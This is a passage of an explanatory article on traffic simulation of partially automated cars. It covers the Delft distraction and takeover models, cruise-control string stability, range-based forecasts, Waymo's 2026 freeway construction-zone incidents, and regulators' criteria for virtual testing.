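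Outsiders can check the first claim because *Data for: A generic multi-level framework for microscopic traffic simulation* (van Lint and Calvert, 2018) includes the program used in the 2018 experiment. The program is probably a better record of that experiment than the article, which contains misprinted equations and gives the total travel time without a distraction as both 451 and 456 minutes. The program does not cover the later takeover experiments.

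The researchers claim only that their results are plausible. Van Lint and Calvert call full verification "virtually impossible at the moment" because too little is known about the behaviour they model.

Reproducing measured traffic is also much easier than predicting traffic under new conditions. A model with enough adjustable settings can usually match a past traffic jam, and it may predict the next one if drivers behave the same way. Calvert and colleagues accept in their 2020 traffic paper that this is often good enough for ordinary traffic. Partial automation is harder to predict because it gives drivers new tasks, such as taking over at short notice, that do not appear in records of manual driving.

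### The roadside-distraction experiment

Van Lint and Calvert built the original model to study distraction. Their 2018 experiment simulates rubbernecking, in which drivers slow down to look at an accident on the other side of the road. The simulated road is a single 3-kilometre lane with no junctions. Cars enter it for 15 minutes, including a period when traffic is close to the road's capacity.

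The mental demand of looking at the accident starts to rise 400 metres before it, reaches 0.8 of a standard driver's capacity at the accident, stays there for 200 metres and disappears 200 metres later. Van Lint and Calvert suggest thinking of a demand of 0.8 as looking at the accident four fifths of the time. Following another car takes between 0.5 and 1.0 of capacity, depending on the headway. Even a driver with plenty of room therefore reaches a task saturation of 1.3 beside the accident, which lowers awareness from 1.0 to about 0.79.

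The researchers then varied how reduced awareness affected drivers. In the simplest runs, drivers only misjudged gaps, speed differences or both. Other runs added slower reactions, then deliberate caution (a lower desired speed, a longer desired headway or both), and finally differences in skill. They repeated these runs with basic reaction times of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 second, for 72 scenarios in total. A reaction time of zero represents a driver whose anticipation fully makes up for the delay.

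They measured the total time all the cars spent on the road. These are some of the results for drivers whose only error was misjudging what they saw.

| Drivers' error near the accident | Total time | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 456 min | – |
| Half underestimate gaps, half overestimate them | 486 min | 7% |
| All underestimate gaps | 604 min | 32% |
| All underestimate gaps and speed differences | 660 min | 45% |

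In these runs, traffic slowed only when at least some drivers underestimated gaps. Misjudging speed differences alone did not slow traffic, because the speed difference has little effect in the formula when cars travel at similar speeds. When drivers also underestimated gaps, these errors made traffic less steady and produced stop-and-go waves.

Deliberate caution also caused congestion. In one run, drivers perceived everything correctly and reacted as quickly as usual, but they lowered their desired speed and lengthened their desired headway while overloaded. The resulting congestion was heavy and fluctuating, and the change in desired speed had a larger effect than the change in headway. When drivers also differed in skill, cars left the accident site in small groups with larger spaces between them.

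Cars collided in every run with a basic reaction time of 1 second and in some runs with 0.2 or 0.5 seconds. In one run, a driver whose reaction time had risen to well over a second passed the accident safely because the driver had underestimated the gap and so left extra room. Two cars further back, a driver who overestimated the gap hit the car ahead and started a chain of collisions, even though the time to collision suggested that this driver had enough time to respond. Van Lint and Calvert conclude that a short time to collision is neither necessary nor sufficient for a crash. This is a reason for caution about the takeover experiments, which use time to collision as their main safety measure.

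The experiment reproduces some known features of traffic. Its simulated drivers form a jam on the carriageway opposite an accident, as real drivers do. Traffic flow at a given density is lower among simulated cars leaving a jam than among those entering it, as another research group had found. But van Lint and Calvert did not compare their jam with measurements of a real one.

### What a traffic jam reveals about its drivers

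Misjudged gaps and deliberate caution both slowed traffic near the accident, so a jam there is not enough to tell which one caused it. Their effects can be almost identical even for individual cars.

In a line of cars moving steadily at 20 metres per second, an alert driver with the model's standard settings wants a gap of 32 metres, which is 8 metres plus the distance travelled in 1.2 seconds. A driver who sees every gap as a fifth shorter than it is will settle at 40 metres, which looks like 32. A driver who sees perfectly but chooses 1.6 seconds instead of 1.2 will also settle at 40 metres. The two drivers' gaps differ by only a metre at 10 metres per second (25 and 24 metres) and at 30 metres per second (55 and 56 metres), so data from a road sensor could hardly distinguish them.

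The first driver, who is wrong about the road and probably doesn't know it, has much less control than the second. The second has noticed that the situation is demanding and has compensated, as a driver in control should. Better information about the gap might let the first driver follow more closely, but the second already has that information and may be right to stay back.

If traffic regularly jams where automated cars hand over to their drivers, the drivers may be misjudging gaps, as in the Delft simulation, or driving cautiously while they get their bearings. The automation may also have widened the gaps before handing over, as in the TransAID model, in which case the designers chose the behaviour that slows the traffic. Researchers could fit a model based on any of these explanations to the same jam, so a good fit would not show whether the people in the cars had control.

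To find out, researchers would have to measure something other than traffic, for example by asking drivers to estimate gaps or recording where they look. They could also study situations in which the explanations lead to different behaviour, such as when a car quickly approaches a slower one. The Delft model suits this work because its separate layers let researchers calibrate and test one human effect at a time, as van Lint and Calvert point out.

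### What the takeover model leaves out

The 2020 takeover experiments leave out lane changes, differences between drivers, calibration and faulty automation. Some of these omissions make automation look safer than it is, while others could bias the results in either direction.

**Lane changes.** Leaving out steering could make crashes in the emergency experiment too frequent or too rare, because the driver can't steer around the obstacle but also can't swerve into a neighbouring car, which happened in the Daimler driving simulator. The effect on congestion is also unclear. Cars changing lanes could fill the spaces that takeovers leave behind, but each one also cuts the headway of the car it moves in front of, whose driver may brake. In *An Approach for Handling Uncertainties Related to Behaviour and Vehicle Mixes*, Olstam, Johansson and colleagues (2020) found that the most assertive automated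 cars they simulated increased traffic flow more than ordinary automated cars did, except on a motorway with ramps, where disturbances from lane changes cancelled most of the advantage. A model without lane changes could therefore exaggerate the benefits of short gaps.

**Differences between drivers.** Simulating identical drivers probably makes crashes look too rare, because it leaves out the slowest drivers. The effect on congestion depends on how drivers differ. Calvert and colleagues suspect that more variety would make congestion worse, but in the 2018 experiment, replacing half of the drivers who underestimated gaps with drivers who overestimated them reduced the extra travel time from 148 minutes to 30.

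**Calibration.** Errors in uncalibrated settings can partly cancel out. The simulated drivers react faster than those at Daimler, which makes takeovers look safer, but they get no warning, which makes takeovers look more dangerous. The congestion result is especially sensitive to calibration because the simulated traffic uses 96% of the road's capacity. If drivers wanted a time gap of 1.1 seconds instead of 1.2, it would use 90%, leaving more room to absorb a disturbance. At 1.3 seconds, the road could carry only about 2,150 of the 2,200 vehicles that arrive each hour, so a jam would form even without a takeover.

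Leaving faulty automation out of the simulation almost certainly makes automation look too safe, since the driver never has to catch an unannounced failure. It probably also makes traffic look too smooth, because the car never brakes for something that isn't there.

### Simulated and measured cruise control

Even automation that perceives everything correctly can disturb traffic by the way it follows other cars. Engineers call a line of vehicles string stable if a change in speed shrinks as it passes from each vehicle to the next. If the change grows, light braking at the front can make cars further back stop.

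Small differences compound quickly. Suppose each car amplifies the speed change of the car ahead by 10%. After two following cars the change is 21% larger, which would be easy to miss in a test, but after 24 it is almost ten times its original size. If each car instead reduced the change by 10%, only 8% of it would be left after 24 cars.

The automation in the Delft model is very close to the boundary between stability and instability. A standard stability calculation for small disturbances gives a simple condition when the maximum acceleration a equals the comfortable braking rate b, as it does in the 2020 experiments:

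a × T² ≥ s₀

T is the desired time gap and s₀ is the gap at a standstill. With the Delft values, the left side is 3 × 1.44, or 4.32, and the right side is 8, so the line of cars is slightly unstable. At 30 metres per second, each car amplifies a disturbance by at most about 0.3%, which adds up to less than 10% over 24 cars.

Real-vehicle tests have shown that some production cruise-control systems amplify speed disturbances from the traffic ahead, according to the research summary in *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026). *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025) cites a study described in its title as a "requiem" for the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control on motorway traffic. But *SSP-DMGTimeNet* also cites field experiments in which suitably controlled automated vehicles suppressed stop-and-go waves.

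*Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) compares real human drivers with simulated commercial cruise control over a longer line of cars. In an experiment in Hefei, China, 25 people drove one behind another, and small changes in the leader's speed did not grow into stop-and-go waves. The researchers then simulated a line of cars using cruise-control settings derived from measurements of commercial vehicles, and similar small changes produced six bands of slow traffic. These bands appeared only in simulation, because nobody had recorded a large line of cars using cruise control in everyday traffic.

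Shorter tests can give a more favourable impression. Olstam and colleagues report test-track experiments with three cars in the European project CoEXist. The automated cars followed smoothly and varied less than human drivers. When they could communicate, they drove safely at headways of 0.3 or 0.6 seconds, and they dropped further back when researchers switched the communication off. These were prototypes with one control strategy, and a line of three cars is too short to show whether a small disturbance would eventually grow into a large one.

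Before the Delft researchers built the takeover model, they predicted that cars with low-level automation would initially have a small negative effect on mixed traffic. The prediction, in *Will automated vehicles negatively impact traffic flow?* (Calvert, Schakel and van Lint, 2017), came from a simulation that they had calibrated and validated with measurements. According to Olstam and colleagues, the simulated cars had adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance.

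Measurements of commercial cruise control also suggest worse traffic, which gives the 2017 forecast some support. They don't confirm the size of the effect, and a simulation can correctly predict worse traffic but get the cause wrong. Cars that keep long gaps reduce the road's capacity even if they follow smoothly, but jams can also form at short gaps if cars amplify disturbances. These problems need different fixes, and shortening the gaps to increase capacity could make the amplification worse.

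The 2017 study is better supported than the takeover model because it was compared with measured traffic. But that comparison cannot validate behaviour that was missing from the measurements. Olstam and colleagues note that the study gave automated cars the same range of behaviour whatever their share of traffic, although later generations of these cars will probably drive differently from the first.

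### Giving a forecast as a range

Nobody knows how automated cars will drive in the 2030s, so a single forecast of their effect on traffic would be misleadingly precise. Olstam and colleagues instead define several driving styles and simulate each one.

A cautious car keeps enough distance to stop even if the vehicle ahead stops instantly. At 30 metres per second, a car that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres, compared with the 44 metres that the Delft formula requires. A normal car keeps gaps similar to a human driver's but behaves more consistently. An "all-knowing" car predicts what everyone around it will do and can safely keep short gaps. Olstam and colleagues also describe a "rail-safe" car, which follows a fixed path and brakes for anything in its way, but they left it out of the simulations because it mainly suits shuttles.

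They tested the other three styles and combinations of them on four types of road, raising the share of automated cars from 0 to 100% in steps of 10%. They ran every combination of style, share and traffic demand ten times with different random variations. Cautious cars reduced the number of vehicles that could get through, while normal and all-knowing cars increased it.

In *Effects on Traffic Performance Due to Heterogeneity of Automated Vehicles on Motorways*, Postigo, Olstam and Rydergren simulated the same three styles on a motorway with an entry and an exit. They combined 21 mixes of automated cars with different shares of human drivers and levels of demand, giving 742 scenarios. The road could carry almost twice as many vehicles with only all-knowing cars as with only cautious ones, and every other mix fell between those extremes. On a busy road, the choice of driving style could therefore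 determine whether a forecast shows capacity rising or falling. At lower demand, most mixes let the same number of vehicles through, but the delays still differed.

A range also helps identify which assumption matters most. When Postigo and colleagues switched off the brick-wall rule, cautious cars still reduced capacity, but by less. They suspect the rule prevents cars from merging, because the required gap almost never appears in heavy traffic. Given this result, road authorities could study entry ramps before many cautious cars arrive, even without knowing which forecast is right.

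Real outcomes could fall outside these ranges, which also do not show how likely each outcome is. Both studies assume that automated cars perceive their surroundings correctly, apart from limits on how far they can see and how many vehicles they can detect. Olstam and colleagues also leave out handovers between automated and manual driving, so a car that stopped driving itself at roadworks could produce worse traffic than anything in the range.

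The same approach would suit the Delft takeover model. Researchers could repeat the motorway experiment with drivers who underestimate gaps, overestimate them or do both, and test each group with several warning times and desired headways. The results would probably range from no congestion to severe congestion. That range is wide, but it would be more informative than six runs in which every driver makes the same mistake.

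### Road closures that Waymo's cars did not recognise

A simulation that assumes perfect perception excludes failures like those of Waymo's driverless taxis in 2026. On 11 April, one car drove past signs closing a freeway ramp in Phoenix and entered a planned construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo's cars "did not recognize" the signs, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reported 13 such incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area and a resulting recall of about 4,000 vehicles.

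Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May to work on the problem. It began to bring them back on 29 July, Engadget reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Three cars then entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), the department noted that the incidents had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps, and cited a separate incident involving highway patrol vehicles. Waymo extended the pause to its other markets while it evaluated its cars' performance.

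The Delft simulation could not produce this failure even if its automation made small measurement errors. The simulated car reacts only to the vehicle ahead, not to signs, cones or workers, so it cannot misread them. Random errors in the measured gap would make the car follow less smoothly but would not make it mistake a closed road for an open one.

Ordinary random errors would also be too independent of one another. Five of the six Phoenix incidents happened on the same day, presumably because cars running the same software met similar signs. A simulation that gave each car its own small chance of making a mistake would spread the mistakes over time and place, but real software can work well for months and then fail in several cars on one day. The return of the problem after Waymo's corrective work also matters for modelling. A software update can change how a car behaves, so evidence that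 a model matched the old version may not apply to the new one.

A car with a driver might not have done better, because without a takeover request the driver would have had to notice the signs, realise that the car had missed them and intervene.

Overall, Waymo's published analyses have nevertheless found far fewer injury crashes among its cars than among comparable human drivers. This is strong evidence that automation can perform well without perfect perception, at least on the kinds of road where Waymo's cars have driven most. It is also relevant to the choice between automating fully and relying on an occupant, because these cars had no one in the driver's seat.

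The record is much less informative about unusual conditions. If a fleet drove 100 million miles and one mile in 10,000 involved a freeway closure, to use invented numbers, its record would include only 10,000 such miles, and even a serious weakness there would hardly change the average. A car that enters a work zone without hitting anything isn't counted as a crash. Freeways were also a fairly small part of Waymo's service, available in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

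The crash record of driverless taxis provides no direct evidence about cars that hand control to an occupant, because no taxi passenger has to look up from a phone, understand a traffic situation and start braking. A private car with equally capable automation could have a much worse record if its drivers took over badly. It could also have a better one, since an attentive driver might have stopped at the ramp signs. To compare the two designs, researchers would need crash data from cars with handovers on similar roads, including what happened in the seconds after each handover.

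### What regulators require of virtual tests

Regulators face the same problem when a manufacturer offers simulations as evidence that a car is safe. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted its first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and keep monitoring it on the road. Test environments, including virtual ones, must meet "strict credibility criteria" (UN News, 2026).

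Simulation is not sufficient evidence on its own. A parallel set of global rules requires a combination of virtual, test-track and real-world testing, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS: Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). This would help to reveal situations that a simulation omits because its designers overlooked them. If they forgot about ramp closures when they wrote the software, they may well have left them out of the virtual tests too, but a test on real roads could still encounter one.

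The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, sets out more specific criteria. It requires evidence about five properties of a simulation, and these properties can also be used to assess the Delft takeover model.

| Property | What the manufacturer must establish | Delft takeover model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the simulation can represent, and the risks of relying on it | Following and braking in one lane; its authors state many of the limits |
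| Accuracy | How well it reproduces measured data | No calibration against traffic data |
| Correctness | Whether its data and algorithms are sound | Plausible results, but misprinted equations and arbitrary settings |
| Usability | Whether users have the training and procedures to run it properly | A custom research program |
| Fitness for purpose | Whether it suits the vehicle and the conditions under assessment | Suited to exploring ideas, not to approving a car |

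The model was meant as a proof of concept, and its inaccuracy alone would rule it out for predicting real traffic. Inaccuracy would also rule out the cyclist simulation by Calvert and Mecacci. The CoEXist driving styles come closer because the researchers based the following behaviour partly on test-track measurements. But they had no field data for lane changes, and two of the styles represent cars that do not exist yet.

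Regulators also have to approve a particular vehicle with particular software, whereas these traffic models usually represent automated cars in general. A manufacturer could narrow this difference by connecting its actual driving software, along with detailed models of its sensors and brakes, to simulated traffic. Olstam and colleagues call this "nanoscopic" modelling. The traffic model would then provide realistic surroundings for the car under test, and the manufacturer could repeat some of the simulated situations on a track to check the results.

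The UN rules cover only systems that perform the entire driving task, so they do not apply to the level 2 cars in the Delft experiments. A level 3 system performs the entire task until it hands over to the driver, so its manufacturer might want to include simulated drivers in the evidence. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft guidance to the rules covers both the credibility of simulations and interactions between the system and its users. A manufacturer that relied on simulated takeovers would presumably have to show that its simulated drivers behave like real ones, including those who respond late, steer the wrong way or do not respond at all.
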